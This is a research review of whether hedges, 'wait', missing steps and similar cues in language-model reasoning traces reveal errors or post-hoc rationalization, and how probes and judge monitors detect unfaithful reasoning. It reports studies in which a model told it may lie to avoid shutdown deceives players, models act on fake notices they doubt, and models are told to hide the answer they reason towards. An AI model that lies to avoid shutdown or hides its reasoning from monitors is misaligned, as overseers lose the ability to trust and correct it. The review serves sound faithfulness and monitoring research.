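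The raters defined hedges narrowly, putting "likely" and "generally" in the same category as a plain statement. At first they agreed poorly on what counted (a kappa of 0.50), and they reached full agreement only after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers. More importantly, they read final answers from models with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level, whereas a long trace gives a model more room to express doubt.

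### Doubts and checks in longer traces

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, developed a score for such traces that sets hedges against signs of checking. It works like this:

1. The researchers ask four language models, five times each, for words that people use when they are unsure and words they use when testing an answer. They keep the words that most runs and most models agree on, and choose the ten most typical of each kind, such as "possibly" and "recheck".
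2. They take 90 traces from the model they want to assess and collect every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them.
3. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, compares each phrase with the two sets of words. Phrases clearly closer to one set join that list, and the researchers discard the rest.
4. They count the phrases from both lists in a new trace and calculate

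ratio = hedges / (checking phrases + 1).

Adding 1 avoids division by zero. A trace with six hedges scores 2 if it has two checking phrases and 6 if it has none. The idea is that a doubt matters less if the model goes on to check it.

Across seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, the ratio predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.75, far better than hedges did in short answers. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage worked about equally well. Putting both measures on a common scale and adding them raised the AUROC to 0.79.

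Of the 1,384 traces with no hedges, 96.1% reached the right answer, compared with about 80% of all traces. These figures imply that about 5% of the wrong traces and 30% of the right ones had no hedges, which gives a likelihood ratio for error of about 0.17. The ratio for a trace with at least one hedge is only about 1.4. In long traces, unlike in short answers, the absence of hedges is more informative than their presence, because most long traces contain a hedge somewhere. However, the pooled figures partly reflect differences between models. More than half of the traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedges, compared with only 4% of those from Qwen3 4B.

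The score also depends on having a separate word list for each model. When Pandey and colleagues used only the general words from the first step, the ratio's AUROC for Claude on one set of questions fell from 0.83 to 0.70. For Claude and two other commercial models, they had only summaries of the reasoning, and all but seven of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 775 summaries contained a hedge. Of the seven without one, only four led to an answer marked as right.

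The researchers also did not test what happens when a prompt discourages hedging or encourages the model to announce checks it doesn't perform. A phrase like "let me verify" lowers the ratio whether or not any verification follows.

### Hard questions and borrowed doubts

Hard questions lead to more errors, and they may also lead to more hedges, even in correct traces. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) controls for difficulty by comparing correct and incorrect traces on the same problem, adjusting for the model and trace length. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, incorrect traces contained 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than correct ones (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69).

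There was no clear effect on Cortes, a set of problems about how things relate to each other. The estimate of 0.82 was larger than the one for H-ARC, but the interval was wide (−0.82 to 2.45) because each model made only five to eight errors. The data are compatible with both no effect and a larger effect than on H-ARC. Wang also counted "wait", "actually" and "hmm" as hedges, so the H-ARC result may come more from words that signal second thoughts than from words like "perhaps".

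Hedges also accompanied errors in a much larger set of short explanations. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), four models sorted teachers' remarks in maths lessons into categories, such as restating a student's idea, and gave a brief reason each time. The researchers compared 30,300 of these labels with experts' labels. The reasons for wrong labels contained more tentative words and fewer causal words such as "because". Words of contrast such as "but" and "however" were about equally common in the reasons for right and wrong labels.

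A program trained on the words in these reasons predicted whether the label was right with an F1 of 0.83, but the reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that flagging every label would have scored about 0.70. The program also learned words tied to particular categories, such as "verbatim", which it associated with correct labels of "restating".

Counting hedging words can mislead, as one of Ahtisham and colleagues' own examples shows. The model's reason for a wrong label includes the words "might not be", which they read as a sign of the model's uncertainty. But the model was describing a student's uncertainty about whether a measurement was the whole volume of a floating object.

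Ahtisham and colleagues describe all of these reasons, for both right and wrong labels, as post-hoc justifications. If they are correct, hedges distinguished right labels from wrong ones in texts that were all post-hoc.

### From error to rationalization

None of these studies tested whether the written reasoning produced the answer. A model may choose the right answer because of a hint and then defend it without hedging. A reader who assumes that traces without hedges are usually right would accept this correct answer but learn nothing about how the model reached it.

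Suppose a hedge were as informative about rationalization as it was about error in the short answers, and that 2% of traces were rationalized, which is close to the share of question pairs that Arcuschin and colleagues flagged for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Out of 1,000 traces, 20 would be rationalized, and about 5 of those would contain a hedge. About 109 of the other 980 would also contain one. Finding a hedge would therefore raise the probability that a trace was rationalized from 2% to about 5 in 114, or a little over 4%. Raising it to 50% would take a cue with a likelihood ratio of 49.

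The probability that a hedged trace is rationalized depends heavily on the base rate. If one trace in five were rationalized, as could happen when many prompts contain a persuasive hint, the same hedge would raise the probability from 20% to about 36%. A reader of a single trace seldom knows the base rate.

It isn't clear whether hedges are evidence for rationalization or against it. Peng and colleagues described reasoning written from a known answer as confident and linear. If they are right, rationalized traces contain fewer hedges than faithful ones, so the likelihood ratio is below 1, and a reader who treats "perhaps" as a sign of rationalization will do worse than one who ignores it.

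### Weak beliefs as a hidden cause

Even if a study found more hedges in unfaithful traces, uncertainty might explain both the hedges and the unfaithfulness. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measured how strongly three small models favoured an answer before they wrote any reasoning, based on how each model spread its probability over the options when it answered directly. A model's initial belief is strong if nearly all the probability is on one option and weak if it is spread evenly.

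The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When its initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning, stated its conclusion more explicitly and gave fewer reasons against the other options. It also kept its original answer more often, which researchers often treat as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. When its belief was weak, its final answer more often differed from the one its reasoning supported, as judged by a vote among four models more advanced than Mistral-7B. The study calls such mismatches unfaithful.

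A weak belief would probably also make a model hedge more, although the study did not count hedges. Hedges would then be more common in traces with a mismatch simply because both are common when the model is unsure. Post-hoc reasoning where the answer is already settled would contain fewer hedges, since it goes with strong beliefs and conclusive wording. A researcher who labeled both kinds of trace "unfaithful" could find more hedges, fewer hedges or no difference, depending on the proportion of each.

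Hint tests are open to the same problem. A hint probably changes a model's answer more easily when the model had no strong view to begin with. Consider a model with these invented rates:

| | Questions it is unsure about | Questions it is sure about |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions | 50% | 50% |
| Traces that contain a hedge | 40% | 10% |
| Hints that change the answer | 30% | 10% |

Suppose that within each column, hedging is independent of whether the hint changes the answer. Three-quarters of the changed answers come from questions the model is unsure about, so hedges appear in 32.5% of the traces where the hint changed the answer and 23.1% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Comparing traces only within each column would give a ratio of 1.

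None of the studies cited here tests hedges against labels from a hint test, with or without a correction for the model's initial confidence. The closest evidence comes from the swapped-photograph experiments with people, where the researchers knew which explanations were for choices the participants hadn't made. The frequency of hedges barely differed between those explanations and explanations of real choices.

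### Models told to deceive

Models instructed to mislead do leave verbal traces. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) built a detective game in which a player questions two AI suspects, both run by GPT-4.1. One is instructed to always tell the truth, and the other may lie to avoid being shut off. Visitors to an Italian science festival finished 415 games and picked the liar in 56.6% of them, where guessing would give 50%.

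The answers themselves differed more than this suggests. The deceptive suspect hedged in 29.8% of its replies and the truthful one in 16.6%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. The deceptive suspect also asked the player three times as many questions (0.36 per reply against 0.12). A statistical rule based on reply length, hedges, question marks and ellipses identified the liar in 75.6% of games, with question marks contributing most. Choosing the suspect who used fewer words was correct 60.8% of the time.

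But the prompts in the game account for part of this signature. They instructed the deceptive suspect to "divert" when the player asked about the crime, and answering with another question is an obvious way to do that. They also instructed the truthful suspect never to withhold information intentionally. Someone applying the rule could also compare the liar with an honest suspect in the same game, which the reader of a single trace cannot do.

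The style of misinformation written on request also depends on the request. For *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote misleading narratives about recent events, and none of the 10,794 candidate narratives gave the reader a concrete instruction. The researchers had to generate false notices with such instructions separately, by telling the models to address the reader and ask for specific actions.

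A request for misinformation also doesn't guarantee false content. Two annotators checked 150 of the original narratives, judged 114 true and found none verifiably false. A detector trained on such material could therefore learn to recognize what a model writes when asked for misinformation, and fail on misleading text written without such a request.

When a model rationalizes unprompted, nobody has told it to divert or to protect a secret, so there is no reason to expect the counter-questions. Hedges might still appear, but the evidence from people doesn't suggest there would be more of them, since liars used slightly fewer tentative words than truth-tellers.

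Another experiment by Kanaan and colleagues comes closer to the unprompted case, because nobody told the models to deceive. The researchers showed five models some of the false notices, such as a fake request for payment, and asked them to rate how credible each was from 1 to 7. They then passed on a user's request to do what the notice asked. Even when a model had rated a notice 3 or lower, it carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

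The user's request was a large part of the reason. When the user merely forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions on notices the models distrusted fell from 67% to 27%. The models had stated their doubts, but the user's instruction often influenced their next actions more than those doubts did.

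## Does "wait" show that the model is still deciding?

A hedge only weakens a claim, but "wait" implies that the model has stopped to reconsider. Researchers can test this by checking which answer the model would give at that point in the trace and whether that answer changes later. If the answer was already fixed, the reconsideration was performative. It wasn't necessarily part of a rationalization, because earlier steps in the trace may have produced the answer.

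### Reading the answer early

Boppana and colleagues tracked the answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, whose questions mainly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. All the questions have four options. At points throughout each trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

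- A probe, a small classifier, read the model's internal activations up to that point. They trained it on MMLU-Redux traces cut off at random places.
- In forced answering, they cut the trace short and made the model pick an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer the model was leaning towards, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no sign. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

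On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, and the monitor caught up later. Averaged over all positions, R1's best probe was right 88% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers then compared how quickly the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose over a trace. A gap of zero between the two rates means that each stretch of text improved both equally. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning appeared performative even on hard questions.

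A probe trained on MMLU-Redux might work less well on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answering, which needs no training, gave similar gaps for R1 (0.505 and 0.010). The monitor was instructed to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, which may explain part of the gap on easy questions.

In one trace, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another trace, R1 favoured an answer based on Python 2 until step 38, when it wrote that the question was about Python 3. The answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues stress that by "performative" they don't mean deceptive, because training rewards R1 for reasoning that leads to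 correct answers, whether or not it informs a reader.

### Second thoughts in confident traces

Gemini also marked inflection points, meaning steps where the model corrected itself, had a realization or questioned what it had written. The prompt listed "wait" and "actually" as typical signs, but restricted the label to genuine changes of course. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These traces had 0.020 inflection points per step, and the others had 0.045. The difference was similar for GPT-OSS (0.053 and 0.096).

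Boppana and colleagues conclude that inflection points are genuine when they appear and occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. A ratio of about two is too small to support "almost exclusively". If the two groups of traces were equally long, about a quarter of R1's inflection points would come from traces where the probe was never in doubt. The other group also includes traces with no large shift, such as one where the probe's confidence stayed at 80% throughout.

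Suppose a trace has 40 steps and inflection points occur at random. A confident trace would then have no inflection points 45% of the time, and a less confident one 17% of the time. Finding none would raise the probability that R1 was confident throughout from 41% to about 66%, while finding at least one would lower it to about 32%.

The researchers also tested whether inflection points, where a model expresses second thoughts, came near changes in its belief. They looked for steps where the probability of the leading answer moved by 20%, then checked the next ten steps for inflection points. On MMLU-Redux, GPT-OSS had inflection points in 59% of the ten-step windows that followed a shift and 35% of those that didn't. For R1, they were about twice as common after a shift. But on GPQA-Diamond the pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS, and the results changed substantially with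 the window length and the size of the shift.

### The sentence that settles the answer

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* looks for the sentence after which the answer stops moving. The researchers tested three smaller models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They cut each trace after every sentence in turn, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence p. The effect of sentence i is

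Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁,

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δ.

Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, even if the climb is gradual, so finding one doesn't prove the model settled suddenly. But in gpt-oss-20b's traces on a set of maths problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In all the traces the researchers kept, confidence then stayed above the level midway between its starting and final values. Gemma often reached the boundary after only 13% to 23% of its text, depending on the question set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models often made a confident guess and later abandoned it, so that part of the reasoning did affect the answer.

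The researchers also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to five. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed the same share after it. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

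This comparison exaggerates the difference because the traces with altered early numbers stopped at the boundary, so they had no later text that might have corrected the mistake. Wrong numbers in the later text can also change 28% of answers, so the model still uses that text to some extent. The paper's claim that the later steps have no causal influence is therefore too strong, although the unaltered later steps did not change the answer.

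The researchers then counted how many sentences had "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among their first three words. The shares were similar on both sides of the boundary. About 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" both before and after it. "Let's" was slightly more common before the boundary in Gemma and gpt-oss-20b, but not in Qwen. These words have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that the answer is still open. If "wait" is spread evenly through Gemma's traces, around four in five uses come after the model has settled, because most of the text does.

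### Evidence about a trace and about a sentence

These results are compatible if second thoughts reflect how hard the model found the question overall. Suppose a model begins 4% of its sentences with "wait" on questions it finds hard and 2% on those it finds easy. Counting the word over a whole trace then helps tell hard questions from easy ones. But if the rate on hard questions is 4% both before and after the answer settles, a particular "wait" doesn't help a reader locate the decision.

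The two studies also used different traces. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* excluded any trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. R1's high-confidence traces would almost certainly have been excluded. The boundary study therefore can't show whether "wait" is rarer when the answer is fixed from the start, which is the case that matters most for post-hoc rationalization. Boppana and colleagues have such traces, but they didn't test whether the confident answers came from a hint or from recall.

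The cues also differed. Gemini classified steps by whether they changed course, while the boundary study counted opening words, including those that introduce a routine check.

### Checks that could have changed the answer

A check can be real even if the answer stays the same. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still checked it, because a different total would have made them reconsider. Researchers can test whether a model's check works this way by introducing an error before it and seeing whether the check corrects the answer.

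In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed numbers in the steps leading up to a correct check. In one example the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored the check and got the answer wrong. They also scored individual steps by measuring how much altering a step changed the model's confidence in its original answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with those altered too, and averaging the sizes of the two changes. On a set of maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, scored 0.005 or less. Most of the low-scoring steps across the models were intermediate calculations, so a step can have almost no effect on the answer even if it doesn't announce a second thought.

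Sentences that open with "wait" can also be either useful or wasteful. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines a trace in which a small Qwen model misread a made-up mathematical operator. An early sentence beginning "Wait, actually, the problem says" brought the model closer to the right reading. In a later one beginning "Wait, but the problem says", the model questioned a step it had already confirmed, which led to about 700 more tokens (words or pieces of words) of unproductive text. This is only one trace, but a search for "wait" would have treated the two sentences alike.

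Even real changes of approach often don't help. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained three small models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces on crosswords, mathematics and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o labelled a trace as containing a shift if words like "wait" accompanied a change of strategy. Only 6.3% of the traces had one. For the smallest model, 2.57% of traces with a shift were right, compared with 16.44% of the rest.

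That comparison is misleading, because about five in six traces with a shift came from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14% and 33%. Comparing traces on the same problem reduced the difference to about 8 percentage points. Much of the apparent harm therefore came from problem difficulty.

The link between shifts and uncertainty also varied by task. When the model's uncertainty rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a shift roughly doubled on crosswords but fell by about 40% on mathematics. So even at the level of whole traces, shifts don't always indicate that the model is unsure.

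Telling a model to reconsider had a better effect. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked for a second attempt and added an instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself rather than the wording.

### Where models get the word

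Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models and found that it usually comes from the training text. Developers have sometimes taken its appearance during reinforcement learning as a sign that a model is learning to question itself. The researchers examined 18 cases where developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of them the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but it wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

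By contrast, 13 of 14 models adopted "wait" after their developers trained them on written reasoning traces. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. In OLMo-3, a model with published intermediate versions, the rate of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a training stage whose data included reasoning traces. Later reinforcement learning raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4 in one version of OLMo-3.

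Reinforcement learning can also stop a model from writing "wait". Kou and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to write the word, then trained it for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" no longer appeared in a sample of three million tokens. A model can evidently get much better at solving problems without writing "wait", so the word's absence doesn't show that the model settled on an answer early.

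If a model has inherited a habit of writing "wait" whether or not it is still deciding, the word is weaker evidence that it is undecided. Suppose a model begins 3% of its sentences with "wait" while undecided and 1% after it has settled, a likelihood ratio of 3. If training adds the word to another 5% of sentences in both states, the rates become 8% and 6%, and the ratio falls to 1.3. If training instead doubles both original rates, the ratio remains 3. A reader therefore can't judge how strong the evidence is from how often a model uses the word.

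A word that a model has copied can still be meaningful, because the model can also learn when to use it. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, so the likelihood ratio rose from 2.4 to 2.9. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that the word would lose its connection with errors.

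A single "wait" can therefore be evidence of a mistake just before it, even if it is poor evidence that the final answer is still undecided. If one step in 50 contained an error, a "wait" would raise the probability of an error from 2% to a little under 6%. The test covers only planted arithmetic errors. Sensitivity to errors also changed little in another version of OLMo-3, which had learned from reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. Anyone using "wait" as a warning sign would therefore have to repeat the test on the model version whose reasoning they are reading.

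Using a model to judge whether a revision really happened, instead of counting words, can also produce errors. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and near the end of reinforcement learning. Weighted to represent all the sentences, the experts' labels implied that the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge model's labels implied that it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge model's labels also showed a rise.

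## Do missing steps and hollow concessions mark rationalized reasoning?

A program can search for the word "wait", but finding a missing step or a hollow concession requires judging the argument. These two cues are also more clearly linked to rationalization, because a writer defending a settled answer may have no valid argument for it and no intention of acting on objections.

### Counting unsupported steps

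Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, audited automatic detectors against the expert labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*, which the experts had based on visible signs such as skipped steps. They used the benchmark's public release of May 2026, and its counts differ from those in the benchmark's own paper:

| | Release (used in the audit) | Benchmark's paper |
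|---|---|---|
| Right answer, faithful | 682 | 605 |
| Right answer, unfaithful | 107 | 185 |
| Wrong answer, faithful | 281 | 189 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 233 | 204 |

Wrong answers account for 69% of the unfaithful traces in the release but 52% in the paper. The release's documentation also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers until the maintainers corrected it. Angdembay and colleagues had worked out which code was which from the stored answers.

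To find unsupported steps, they used a small language model trained to recognise entailment, which judged whether each step followed from the question and all the earlier steps. The table gives AUROCs for this and other signals. The judge's scores cover all 1,303 traces, and the rest cover 633 traces from two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Signal of unfaithfulness | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
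|---|---|---|---|
| More unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| More steps of any kind | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Answer depends less on individual steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Judge model's score | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The number of unsupported steps did no better than the total number of steps. The two were closely correlated (0.86 to 0.89), because a longer trace has more steps that the entailment model can mark as unsupported. The share of steps that were unsupported had an AUROC of 0.528 for right answers and 0.507 for wrong ones, neither reliably different from chance.

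This is weaker evidence against missing steps as a sign of rationalization than it appears. Skipped steps were the experts' most common reason for calling a trace unfaithful, so a good detector of skipped steps should have matched their judgments. The entailment model probably detects different gaps from the ones people notice. It may flag harmless omissions, while a trace that leaves out a whole argument may contain only one bad step.

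A wrong answer was a better sign of an unfaithful trace than any of the automatic measures. The answer was wrong in 69% of the unfaithful traces and 29% of the faithful ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The experts could probably see which answers were wrong, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge, and this may have influenced their labels.

### What the judge noticed

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the question and the whole trace and scored the trace's unfaithfulness from 0 to 100 without being told the right answer. It was the only method that outperformed a baseline that predicts unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong, which scores 0.703 on the full set of traces. The judge's instructions listed "steps that do not support" the answer as a sign of unfaithfulness, and the experts had looked for much the same thing.

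The judge did much worse on wrong answers. One likely reason is that even an honest mistake leaves a flaw in the argument, so a flaw is weak evidence of which wrong answers the experts considered unfaithful. The drop was small in algebra (0.905 to 0.880) and large in logic (0.799 to 0.624). Part of the overall drop comes from the mix of subjects, since answers to very hard biology questions make up 29% of the wrong answers but 1.5% of the right ones.

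Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes on the internal activity of the two open models. On wrong answers from Llama, a probe separated faithful from unfaithful traces with an AUROC of 0.67, but the researchers found no reliable signal in Qwen. On right answers, Qwen's probe reached 0.70, and Llama had too few unfaithful traces to tell. Probes trained on right answers didn't work on wrong ones, and vice versa. For Llama's wrong answers, the probe's scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, and averaging the two raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70. This suggests that the probe picked up something the judge missed when reading the text, though the comparison covers only 144 traces.

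### A score that points the wrong way

The third row of the table comes from a test that deletes one step at a time:

score = average over steps of |P(answer | full trace) − P(answer | trace without that step)|.

Among right answers, the audit found an average score of 0.23 for traces the experts called faithful and 0.41 for those they called unfaithful. The unfaithful traces should have scored lower, because a low score is supposed to indicate that the answer was already settled, as in the tests that cut the reasoning short.

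Angdembay and colleagues explain that a model that can solve a problem can fill in a deleted step and reach the same answer, while a rationalization may be so closely tied to its answer that the model can't recover when a step is missing. This is plausible, but the result is also a reason to doubt the experts' labels. The traces they called post-hoc depended on their written steps more than the others did, which is odd if the answers came first. Either the deletion test or the experts' judgment is a poor guide to what happened inside the model, and comparing them can't show which.

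### Traces with a known history

The researchers therefore made two sets of traces without relying on experts. For one set, they asked seven open models to solve maths problems and also to write "clear, convincing" reasoning towards correct answers that the researchers supplied. Both kinds of trace covered the same problems and ended in the same correct answers, so neither errors nor topics could reveal which traces were rationalizations.

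A classifier that used only surface features of the text was near chance for five of the seven models (AUROC 0.47 to 0.55), but reached 0.64 for Llama and 0.67 for Gemma-4-12B. Probes of internal activity did better in every model, scoring from 0.56 to 0.81. A model's style may therefore barely change even when it openly works backwards from an answer. The classifier may have missed subtler signs, but a program that learned its own features from the text was also near chance for the two models tested (0.50 for Llama and 0.56 for Qwen).

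The researchers built the other set using hints. When Llama or Qwen got a problem wrong, they asked again and added that they thought the answer was X, where X was correct. They kept a trace if the model switched to X without mentioning the hint, which left 185 hinted traces for Llama and 70 for Qwen. They compared these with traces from problems the same model had solved unaided.

Surface features separated these traces from the unaided ones with an AUROC of 0.63 for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen. These are among the better results for wording, but the hinted problems were also harder for the models. A probe given only the question scored 0.65 and 0.66, so most of the signal in the wording could come from problem difficulty. On logic questions, surface features scored only 0.55 and 0.61.

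The hint labels contain errors too. Llama solved 59% of its hinted problems when it tried again without the hint, so luck may explain some of the switches. The deletion score again pointed the wrong way (0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen), which was to be expected because the models had already solved the comparison problems without help.

### Why made-to-order rationalizations did not transfer

Angdembay and colleagues applied probes trained on rationalizations written to order to the traces that experts had labelled, to test whether the probes also detect natural rationalizations. Llama's probe scored 0.43 on wrong answers and 0.56 on right ones, averaged across the model's layers. They found no reliable transfer in Qwen either.

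They conclude that such traces may be the wrong material for training and testing detectors. A model told to justify an answer is openly following an instruction, and the probe may have learned to recognise the effects of that instruction, which a model swayed by a hint never receives. However, the experts chose their cases by visible flaws, which these maths rationalizations may have lacked because they argued for correct answers. The probe could therefore have failed to transfer because of the expert labels as much as the instructed traces.

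Llama's probe for hinted traces did transfer, though weakly. It scored 0.62 on the experts' wrong answers and was not reliably above chance on their right ones, even though all the hinted traces had ended in right answers. Nobody knows what the hinted traces and the experts' wrong answers share, but it doesn't seem to be in the wording, because a text classifier trained on the same hinted traces scored 0.48.

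### Reasoning written backwards

Peng and colleagues studied a larger collection of traces written with the answer in view. Besides the steering score described earlier, they measure how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the trace, ignoring words already in the question and giving rare words more weight. They also measure how much the trace helps a model predict the answer:

recoverability = [log P(A | Q, R) − log P(A | Q)] / [−log P(A | Q)],

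with both log-probabilities averaged over the answer's tokens and negative results set to zero. If the average is −2 without the trace and −1.5 with it, recoverability is 0.25. Honest reasoning should also make its answer easier to predict, so a high value isn't a fault in itself.

In the table, 0 is the average for traces written when the model could not see the answer, and 50 is typical of traces written when it could. The scale for shared words differs slightly because the researchers rescaled each trace before averaging.

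| How the model wrote the trace | Shared words | Steering | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told to hide it, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Wrote an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Peng and colleagues compare the rise in steering when the model has to hide the answer to the way trying not to think of a white bear keeps the bear in mind, but they haven't tested whether the model keeps checking the forbidden answer. The increase is also fragile. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, steering rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, and an apparent increase on an earlier measure disappeared after recalibration. It is safer to conclude that telling a model to hide the answer doesn't make its reasoning independent of that answer.

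Some backwards traces contain wording that shows they were written from the answer. One included the comment that its thought process "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response". Shared words are less reliable evidence. Traces written with the answer in view contained about 13% of its distinctive content, and traces written without it about 6%, but a different, larger model had written those answers. In ordinary use, the same model writes both the trace and the answer, so they would share many words even if the reasoning were faithful.

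Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated from 1 to 5 how well the reasoning stood on its own, without seeing the answer. Both gave slightly higher ratings to traces written under instructions to hide the answer (4.44 against 4.38 from Claude, and 3.69 against 3.58 from GPT-5.4). These differences correspond to an AUROC of no more than 0.53. If hiding the answer increased its influence, the ratings didn't detect it. The judges rated no traces written without access to the answer, so their ratings can't show whether reasoning written backwards from an answer reads differently from reasoning written without one.

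### Many small nudges

An answer can also influence reasoning without leaving an obvious gap. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions that included a professor's hint at a wrong answer. They found 40 questions where the hint raised the chance of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a reasoning trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

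They then cut each trace after its first sentence, its second, and so on. Each time, they pasted the opening into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the trace 100 times. The more of the hinted trace they pasted in, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". A model repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to go back over a step. The hint slightly raises the probability of choices that favour one answer, and each choice can look reasonable by itself.

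Suppose a model makes ten such choices and gives answer B if at least seven favour it. If each choice favours B half the time, the model answers B in 17% of runs. If a hint raises the rate for each choice to 60%, the model answers B in 38% of runs. But a single choice in favour of B is only 1.2 times as likely with the hint as without it. Even a reader who knew both rates and saw seven choices for B and three against could conclude only that this result is about 1.8 times as likely with the hint.

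*Thought Branches* also describes a test in which Qwen3-8B read the same CV under names associated with different ethnicities and genders. Remarks in its reasoning that the candidate's earlier job was "more senior" tended to make rejection more likely. A recruiter might reasonably say this about an overqualified applicant. Only a comparison of many runs can show whether a model says it more often about some applicants than others.

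Like the indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured, these cases are closer to motivated reasoning than to post-hoc rationalization. The hint experiment also doesn't show that the traces were free of logical holes, because the hinted answers were wrong. Macar and colleagues infer that the bias was subtle because the model didn't immediately reverse course when it continued the text without the hint. But a model may continue from a bad step that it would reject if asked to check it.

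The word "wait" was 30% less common in traces written with a hint, so a reader who takes it as a sign of staged deliberation would tend to suspect the wrong traces. However, the figure covers all hinted traces, including those where the hint didn't change the answer. A hint may make a model more confident and so less likely to stop and reconsider.

### When the gap is visible

A missing step is sometimes easy to see. In a proof that Arcuschin and colleagues examined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example, which failed, and then stated a general result. How visible the gap is may depend on whether the model can find an acceptable argument for its answer. On a question about history or law, it can select facts that favour one option. A hard proof allows fewer acceptable arguments, so a model that can state the result but can't derive it may have to skip steps.

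If missing steps do mark rationalized reasoning, they are most likely to expose it when the problem is difficult for the model. But difficulty also makes honest reasoning worse. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, experts judged 38% of traces on hard logic questions unfaithful, compared with 18% on easy ones. *FaithCoT-Bench* attributes the unfaithful traces on hard questions to skipped steps and contradictions. A missing step in a hard proof could mean that the model already had the answer, or that it got stuck and guessed.

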